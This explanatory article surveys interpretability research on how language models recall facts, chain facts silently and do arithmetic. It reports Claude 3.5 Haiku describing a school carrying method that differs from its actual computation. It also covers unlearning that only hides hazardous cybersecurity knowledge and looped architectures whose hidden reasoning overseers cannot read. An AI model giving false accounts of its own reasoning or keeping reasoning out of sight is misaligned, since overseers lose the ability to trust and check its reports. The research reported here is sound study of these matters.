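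One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which promotes "John" in prompts about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron's activation a is negative, so it adds a positive multiple of −w, where w is its output vector. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John".

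This neuron contributes equally well to both facts, so it can't hold either by itself. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually have several routes to the output, and that it usually takes changes to many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong. But the neurons on these routes mostly stand for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable, at least in the models they studied. Researchers separately dispute whether neurons are good units for explaining models in general. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also argues that they are.

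Redundancy makes it harder to delete knowledge from a model. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

### When the model doesn't know the answer

The steps described so far can produce an answer even when the model has no relevant fact. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar, but in training text such a sentence would almost always continue with a sport. In the additive picture, the relation promotes sports in general, and nothing about the subject favours a particular one.

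When asked the same thing as a question in a chat, the model apologized and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to trace the difference and published the results on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025.

In the graph for the apology, features related to sports still promote the name of a sport, but a second, parallel circuit outweighs them. This circuit centres on a group of "can't answer" features, which are also active when the model corrects a user's premise or says it lacks information. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate this group directly, so declining to answer is the default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate the group, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

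For a well-known name, other features counteract the default. When the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Roughly,

"can't answer" activity ≈ chat format + unfamiliar name − known entity

With the apology suppressed, the ordinary recall circuit determines the reply, and the model answers "Basketball".

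The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed "known answer" features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Other tests gave weaker support for this circuit. Activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. The circuit is probably real, but other components must also influence whether the model answers.

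This circuit can fail because the "known" features can respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the fact in question. For example, when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. The wrong answer was plausible because Karpathy is known for work in that field.

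When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features. When the researchers strongly reduced the activity of these "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to name a paper.

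## Chaining two facts without writing down the middle step

A model can complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by combining two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call Texas the bridge entity because it connects the two facts without appearing in the prompt. A model could also link Dallas directly to Austin, since the two names often occur close together in ordinary text, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model took both steps.

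### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. This "say a capital" group and the Texas features then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", and Haiku uses both routes at once.

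The last step resembles the additive recall of a single fact. One contribution favours Texas, the other favours capitals, and "Austin" benefits from both.

The researchers tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" group largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the "say a capital" group but not the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model continued with words that aren't capitals. The model therefore processes the two halves of the question on largely separate paths that meet near the output.

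For a more direct test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, all of them to places that weren't US states.

The swap is good evidence for the two-step route, since "Dallas" was still in the prompt and the shortcut still favoured "Austin". It doesn't measure how much each route normally contributes, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate California.

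Other evidence suggests that models can chain facts without a shortcut, but only for some kinds of question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models chained the facts 80% of the time when the middle item was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

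### Reading and swapping the middle item

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) introduces the J-lens, which translates a vector in a middle layer into words the model is likely to produce, and uses it to study two-hop questions in larger Claude models. The J-lens works on the model itself, whereas an attribution graph requires a trained substitute for the model's MLPs.

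For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute one matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂x_final(i′) / ∂x_ℓ(i), over 1,000 prompts and all positions i′ ≥ i

The derivative describes how a small change to the vector at position i in layer ℓ would change the final-layer vector at the same or a later position. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that are particular to one text and keeps the general tendency to say a word. To read a vector x from layer ℓ, they calculate

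lens(x) = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ x))

where U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the final normalisation, and vectors are columns. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score. With the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ, the result is the logit lens, the method that Geva and colleagues used to read the attributes of "Iron Man". The J-lens gives readable results in some earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't.

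The product U J_ℓ also assigns each token a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can use the lens to edit a vector as well as read it. Suppose the part of a vector along the "spider" and "ant" directions is 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant". A swap changes this to 0.5 of "spider" and 4 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

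The researchers repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the middle item in each with a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer then matched the new item in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle item took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers themselves, so the model seems to use the middle item before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against another explanation for these swaps, that the direction for "spider" already contains some "8" and the direction for "ant" some "6". In that case, swapping the middle item would change the answer directly and should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers.

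A second experiment tested whether the part of the vector that the lens can read is the part that matters. The researchers averaged the model's activations over prompts that imply the same middle item in different ways, such as several indirect descriptions of China, and subtracted the average for all items. They then split the result in two. The J-space component is a combination of at most 25 J-lens directions, and it typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. Everything else went into the remainder. Over 90 prompts, they swapped each part separately:

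| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held at its original value | 6% |

The third row explains most of the result in the second, because swapping the remainder works mainly when later layers can use it to rebuild the J-space component. This component is a small part of the vector but has most of the effect on the second step. Recalling a single fact seems to depend on it much less. When the researchers removed the strongest J-lens directions at every position, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning. They count one-step recall among the tasks that don't depend on the J-space.

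The 30% of swaps that failed in the two larger models are harder to interpret. A shortcut may have outweighed the new middle item. The lens may also have missed part of the original middle item, because it has directions only for single tokens and many names are several tokens long.

### Why the second lookup can come too late

When the word "Texas" is in the prompt, early and middle layers can retrieve facts about the state at that word, and later attention heads can extract one of them. In the Dallas prompt, Texas is the result of a lookup, so it becomes available only partway through the layers, and the layers that would normally retrieve facts about it may already have run.

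Suppose a 32-layer model retrieves facts about named things only in layers 1 to 15, but doesn't identify Texas until layer 18. It can't then get from Texas to Austin, even though it stores both facts needed for the chain. It would have to identify Texas earlier or store the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas again in a layer above 18. Moving to a later token doesn't help, because attention heads can use only results from lower layers.

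*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses back-patching as one test of this problem. Back-patching takes a vector from a later layer and inserts it into an earlier layer in a second run, so the layers in between can process it again. This gives the model another chance to do the second lookup. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists back-patching among early work that improved performance on multi-step questions. If a back-patch produces the right answer, the model must have had the knowledge it needed. But the patch also gives the model extra computation, which could help even if timing wasn't the problem.

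Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. Introducing the material in a planned order reduced the data requirement but didn't remove it.

This is much worse than k-hop induction, where each additional layer roughly doubles the number of steps. The difference probably arises because a fact in the weights, unlike a link in the prompt, has no position in the text, and the model can't look it up until it has computed what to look up.

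### Facts that were never part of a chain

Even a model with enough layers can chain two facts only if its upper layers have learned the second fact in a form they can use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested this with an eight-layer model and invented facts, which ruled out shortcuts from ordinary text. The 40,000 facts each linked one of 2,000 entities to another through a relation. During training, the model saw every fact on its own and also saw 273,600 two-step chains, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a chain.

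The researchers then tested new chains of four kinds. The last column is for a modified model with looped layers:

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in chains | Used in chains | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Never in a chain | Used in chains | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Used in chains | Never in a chain | Near chance | 97% |
| Never in a chain | Never in a chain | Near chance | 84% |

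The standard model could recall all the facts in the last two rows, but further training didn't help it combine them. Its success depended on whether the second fact had been part of a chain.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues first located the middle item. Each chain has three tokens: an entity, a first relation and a second relation. By layer 5, the vector at the first relation contained the middle item. The researchers then replaced this vector with one for the same item, taken from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the model fail. Later the model usually still succeeded, and this change came at about the same time as it began to solve new chains. It had learned to represent an item in the same way whichever fact led to it. This happened first for facts that had been in chains and later for the others, which explains why the second row of the table improves later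 than the first.

The second step fails for a different reason. When the model learns a fact on its own, the lower layers can produce the answer, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that, for single facts, one fixed matrix could reproduce almost everything that happens between layer 5 and the output. The matrix did much worse for chains, where the upper layers still have to combine the middle item with the second relation. The upper layers learn to do this only for facts that appeared as the second step of a chain in training.

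The researchers confirmed this by training only the upper layers on the missing facts. They supplied each fact as a pair of internal vectors instead of tokens. The model then did much better on the last two rows of the table, even though this extra training contained no chains.

Looped layers remove the need for this extra training. The looped model runs one set of four layers twice, so any fact it can look up in the first pass is also available in the second. For this to work, the middle item must look like an ordinary input after the first pass, and it does. The similarity between the middle item at layer 5 and the same item at layer 1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

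Looping also helped with real facts in natural language, though less. When the second fact had never appeared in a chain, a GPT-style looped model scored 79% if the first fact had appeared in one and 66% if it hadn't. A Llama-based looped model scored 74% and 62% in the same two cases. These are small models trained for this one task, so the experiment shows one way chaining can fail, and large pretrained models may have other problems.

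Some results from larger models fit this account. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned existing models on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly but combined two of them no better than chance. They could, however, combine an invented fact with a natural one. This may be because the natural fact had already been part of chains in pretraining, but the training data are too large to check easily.

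Ordinary text may also give models little practice in chaining. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch on web text and asked them a simple two-step question. The prompt lists three people's birth years, then matches each of three new people with someone on the list born in the same year. The model must give the birth year of one of the new people. Random guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

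After a trillion tokens of training, almost every model stayed within five percentage points of that figure. The exceptions were transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50%. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The same models were right at least 99% of the time when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly.

The prompt contains all the facts in this test, so it's closer to two-hop induction than to the Dallas question. Depth can't be the main obstacle, because the five-layer models that Musat and colleagues analyzed learned two-hop induction when trained on it, and the 8-billion-parameter models have 32 layers. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of this reasoning to the training data from early on. The 8-billion-parameter models were base models with no further training, and he expects that larger ones may well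 learn the skill.

### Does the middle item always come first?

The account so far implies that the middle item appears in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. Liu and colleagues dispute this for longer chains. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that chain two, three or four real facts, and analyzed the cases where the model correctly answered both the whole question and each single-fact question.

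They read the vectors with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector from one prompt into a placeholder in another and lets the model continue writing. If the continuation names Texas, the vector counts as containing Texas. For each item, they recorded the earliest layer at which this worked. Averages before any filtering were:

| Steps | Llama 3: first middle item, at the subject | Llama 3: answer, at the last token | GPT-J: first middle item, at the subject | GPT-J: answer, at the last token |
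|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

In Llama 3, the answer to a four-step question could be read at an earlier layer than even the first middle item. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They found none in two-step questions, which most earlier work had used, and report that it becomes more common as chains get longer. In GPT-J, the averages in the table keep the expected order even for four-step questions. But if one looks only at the last token, the answer to these questions appears before all three middle items in both models.

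Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, at several tokens, and that later attention layers select from them. The recalled facts may include the answer before the model has worked through the chain, in which case the answer acts as a kind of intuition. They describe step-by-step circuits as the most prominent pattern within this broader process.

But an answer can be readable early even if the model hasn't worked it out. If a long question ends by asking for a country's official language, a model could produce "English" from the form of the question alone, because it is a likely answer whatever the country is. Patchscopes could also make the order look inverted, because the model keeps processing the vector after it is inserted. A vector that contains only Texas might lead the model to write about Austin.

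Information can also be readable without the model using it. In J-lens experiments on Spanish passages, the lens showed the word "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language and changed the author from "García Márquez" to "Hugo", but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish.

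In a causal test, Liu and colleagues added noise to the subject of the question, as in causal tracing, but then inserted the resulting activations one at a time into a normal run. They found that early activity at the last token can influence the choice of answer, more so in the weaker model and in longer chains. This shows that information from the subject arrives early and has an effect, but not that this information is the answer itself, or that the model would give the same answer if the middle item were different.

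Swapping the middle item tests that dependence more directly, and in two-step questions the answer usually changes to match. A comparable test on four-step questions would do more to settle the dispute than finding the earliest readable layer. For now, inversion is good evidence against a strict rule that each item appears only after the one before it. But a model that shows inversion could still be following the chain while also using a shortcut, as Haiku does with Dallas.

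Llama 3's accuracy may also be a sign of shortcuts. By Liu and colleagues' counts, it correctly answered 59% of the 1,029 two-step questions for which it knew every individual fact. It answered 41% of such questions correctly when they had three steps, and 41% when they had four. If each step needed its own group of layers, four steps should be harder than three. But the questions may differ in other ways, such as how easy the answers are to guess.

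### Why writing out the middle step helps

A model that first writes "Dallas is in Texas" turns the middle item into a token. That token enters the first layer at a new position, so the model can use all its layers to look up the capital of Texas, as it would for any single fact. This solves the timing problem. It also avoids the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, because the model now looks up the second fact from a written word, as it did when it learned that fact.

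Writing out intermediate steps therefore lets a model do more calculations in sequence. In a model with L layers, the longest series of dependent calculations before the first output token passes through L layers, however long the prompt is. Each written token allows another pass, so after n written tokens the longest series can pass through up to (n + 1) × L layers. Only the chosen token carries information from the last layer back to the first, but attention heads can still read vectors computed at earlier tokens in the layers below them.

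A model can also combine silent and written steps. Allen-Zhu points out that one that can take two silent steps for each written step could reason twice as deeply with the same amount of writing.

Extra tokens can help even if they contain no reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to each question and required an immediate answer. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect in other models.

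The numbers can't add depth, because they are fixed in advance and carry no results from the upper layers back to the first. But they give the model more positions to work at in parallel. When a question is repeated, the second copy of each word can also draw on the end of the question, which the first copy couldn't. So some failures at silent chaining must have causes other than a lack of layers.

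### How far recent models get without writing

Greenblatt's questions combine facts that are unlikely to appear together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. In January 2026, the results with filler numbers or, for GPT-4, the best of several setups were:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
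|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four steps. The Gemini figures are slightly uncertain because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but the model may occasionally have reasoned without that reasoning being reported.

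By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle longer chains. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. One group of prompts asks for the inventor after whom a capital's airport is named, then for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The easiest version names the capital, Belgrade. The others describe it less and less directly:

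| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens for any answer. The test was informal, and a model might sometimes skip a step, but the prompts were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

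One possible reason is that Astra reportedly reuses some of its layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes the likely design as a looped transformer, which can run the same layers several times on an input before it produces a token. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the reports alarmed some safety researchers because people can't read reasoning that stays inside the model. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the model's use of this design.

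Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, argues that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. But repeated layers and extra ordinary layers may differ for chains of facts. An extra ordinary layer helps with the second lookup only if it has learned the relevant fact, while a repeated layer makes facts the model has already stored available again. Zhang and colleagues found this advantage in their small models.

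Subramani suggests the same explanation for Astra and adds that a loop can pass back far more information than one written token. On his account, looping could help a lot even if it less than doubles the model's depth. OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model. We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing Astra with Sol, because the two models probably differ in much more than looping. A better test would compare two models with the same training data and total depth, only one of which reuses its layers.

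## Adding two numbers by parallel routes

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95" without writing out any steps. It estimates the size of the sum and works out the last digit in parallel, then combines the two. People instead learn at school to add the last digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's circuit with an attribution graph, and Lindsey and colleagues then looked for other uses of its features.

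### From 36 and 59 to 95

Attention heads copy information about both numbers to the "=" token, where features combine it. To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity at "=" on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a particular pair of last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

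In the graph for 36+59, these features form two main routes:

| Route | Input feature | Lookup feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Add something near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Another route, of medium precision, helps narrow down the size of the sum. The routes feed into features for sums that end in 95, which raise the logit of "95".

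Neither route is enough alone. Two numbers below 100 can have 20 different sums that end in 5, and the estimate is too rough to distinguish 92 from 95. Together, the two routes are enough if the estimate is off by less than five, because the nearest other numbers ending in 5 are 85 and 105. The model doesn't need a separate carrying step either, because the estimate of 92 already rules out 85, the answer without the carried 1.

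The routes can combine by simple addition, as in the recall of a single fact. In this made-up example, the size route's contribution falls by 1 for every step away from 92:

| Contribution to the logit | 85 | 92 | 95 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −1 | 6 | 3 | −7 |
| Last digit | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

If every whole number is a candidate, the size route alone would give "95" a probability of about 2%. Combining it with the last digit raises this to 77%.

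### Why the circuit has lookup features

A single feature can't detect exactly the pairs of numbers that add up to 5, for the same reason that adding scores for each name can't single out "Michael Jordan". If the feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, because its inputs for the first two problems have the same total as its inputs for the other two.

An intermediate layer of lookup features solves this problem. Each feature responds to a particular combination, such as 6 and 9, and later features can group the combinations that give the same result. For last digits, the lookup features amount to a memorised addition table, which has 55 entries if the order of the digits doesn't matter.

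Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing features in the original model. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the rest of the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the size features for the inputs weakened the size route but left the last digit intact. Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers.

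These results support two separate routes, though not every detail is predictable. The answer 98 ends in 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest. Like other attribution graphs, this one doesn't explain how the heads find the two numbers.

### The model's explanation of its method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school and said it "carried the 1". They traced the answer "95" in that conversation and found the same features as in the shorter prompt. The explanation is partly right, since the model does look up 6+9, but the graph shows an estimate of the sum's size instead of a carry.

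The researchers attribute the mismatch to training, which does nothing to make the model's explanation of addition match how it adds. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever changes to its weights improve its predictions.

### The same lookup in dates and tables

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where the model has to predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes that began at minute 6 ended at minute 45. In a business table, it is active where costs rise by roughly 9,000 a month and the last figure was 26,880.

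The addition circuit also helps to predict dates in academic citations. The first volume of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1960, so the date of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The attribution graph for this citation contains five features from the simple addition problems, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

To test whether the lookup matters here, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9+9=18. This is good evidence that the model uses the same lookup for the citation as for plain addition. It is still unknown how the model detects that a citation calls for addition and selects the numbers to add.

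### Results that feed a further step

In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model should compute 9 but not output it. Haiku correctly outputs 27. In its attribution graph, the features for 4+5 promote "9" as an answer by default, but they also activate features that use 9 in the multiplication. Other features, which represent the type of expression, promote this second use. The graph suggests that the model can use one lookup for both final and intermediate results, and that the context determines which effect is stronger.

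Longer calculations show the order of the steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens, which reads words from the middle layers, to Claude Opus 4.5 on "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", where the intermediate results are 21 and 42 and the answer is 49. None of these numbers appeared in the first third of the model. All three then rose in the J-lens rankings together and separated about 71% of the way through the model. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

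*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports that activation patching gave the same order, so the lens readings match the depths at which the results affect the answer. The lens is less reliable for editing numbers. Number words gave poor results in a different test that swapped one concept for another across many questions. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of the vector that the lens can read, or the lens's directions for number words may be inaccurate.

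A model can do such a calculation while writing something else. Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

Swapping results between prompts gives more direct evidence of an intermediate sum. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months as a circle and could move six places round it.

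To show this, the researchers located a small part of the last token's vector that carries the result. They copied it from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model answered 14 or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases and never named a month. In the other direction, copying the result of "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February".

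Converting the sum into a month seems to be a weak point. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, this method still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how the model does the conversion.

### Many overlapping rules

Researchers have also studied addition in the neurons of open models, and have described it in two ways that at first seem incompatible.

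*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, patching whole components identified a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 96%.

In each middle and late MLP, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough for the arithmetic. Many respond to a simple numerical pattern and promote answers that fit it. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to a particular remainder. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the answer comes from combining many rules, each too weak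 to determine it alone.

They sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator into such types. They assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that most activated it overlapped enough with the prompts that type's rule covers. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts its rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer.

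The model's errors also fit this account. Prompts it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than prompts it got right, but together these neurons raised the right answer's logit a little less. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually over training, unlike induction heads, which appear suddenly.

The researchers chose the categories by looking at the neurons, which may be a weakness because a neuron can fit a simple description even if that description is only part of a more regular scheme.

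### Rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose such a scheme. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the vector for a number a is close to

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fitted matrix. The first entry places the numbers along a line. Each pair of cosine and sine places them on a circle that repeats every T numbers, like a clock with T hours. A line and one circle form a helix, and this version has four circles.

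On a clock whose hand makes one full turn every T numbers, adding two numbers means adding their rotations. With T = 10, the hand for 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and the hand for 59 is at 0.9. These add up to 1.5 turns, which leaves the hand at 0.5, or a last digit of 5. With T = 100, the rotations add up to 0.95 of a turn, or 95. The T = 100 clock could in principle give the answer alone, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart with T = 10 and 180 degrees apart with T = 2, so the smaller clocks help to separate neighbouring answers.

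To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a problem, then replaced the new number's vector with the helix fitted to the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original number's actual vector. A nine-dimensional summary of the vectors from principal component analysis (PCA) raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplication by 1.5, where it raised the logit by 5.16, compared with 6.65 for PCA. The vectors must therefore contain other useful information about numbers.

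The gap in this account is the rotation itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that some MLPs receive the helices for the two numbers and write the helix for their sum, but not how. One candidate is the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which requires the model to multiply information about one number by information about the other. They couldn't isolate this calculation in the model.

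### Which layers and tokens do the work

The studies of open models agree fairly well on where addition happens:

| Stage, at the last token | GPT-J (28 layers) | Llama 3 and 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers arrive | Mostly layers 9–14 | Layers 15–16 |
| MLPs compute the sum | Layers 14–18 | From about layer 16, including 18 |
| The answer becomes visible in the output scores | Layers 19–27 | Around layer 24 |

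The GPT-J figures come from Kantamneni and Tegmark, and the Llama figures combine several studies. Nikankin and colleagues found that a trained classifier could read the answer in Llama3-8B only at the last token, starting around layer 16. With the logit lens, which needs no training, the answer becomes readable in later layers.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of the Llama sequence in *All for One*. Through layer 14, they replaced each token's vector with its average over many problems that kept that token but varied the other numbers. A token's vector could therefore represent its own number and the kind of problem, but nothing about the other numbers. In layers 15 and 16, the last token could read from all the others. After that, it could read only from itself and from a marker at the start of the text that the model needs to function normally.

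With these restrictions, Llama-3-8B still solved 99.5% of the A + B + C problems it could normally solve, so it doesn't need to compute A + B at an earlier token and pass on the result. Three heads each attended mainly to a different one of the three numbers. For two-number addition, the model still solved 85% of the problems it could normally solve.

The restricted model shows what is enough for the task, but the full model could still do some of the computation earlier. Even so, blocking the last token's attention in layer 15 alone badly reduced the full model's performance on every arithmetic task, so the full model also relies on the transfer in that layer. The same scheme worked less well in GPT-J and Pythia, which needed seven or eight layers of transfer and solved just over 60% of the additions they could normally solve.

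The scheme's accuracy also depends on how the problem is worded. It solved all prompts such as "The sum of A and B is", but less than 1% of addition problems about cookies or in Python code. The full model solves nearly all of these problems. To do so, it probably has to work out at earlier tokens which numbers to add, much as Haiku must in a journal citation. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that such tasks need additional components.

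### How the accounts fit together

A neuron that responds whenever a sum has a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 is a heuristic in one account and a point on the five-hour clock in the other, so much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, from 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B.

These neurons make up only 0.2% of that layer's MLP, but removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the others in the layer left accuracy at 86%. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Those in each group respond at regular intervals, as simple rules would, and write to the circle with the same period. Each neuron contributes an arrow on that circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the answer's position. The model uses the same neurons for addition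 and for months, weekdays and hours.

Neurons with short periods help separate the right answer from nearby numbers. Removing only the two neurons with a period of 2 shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity.

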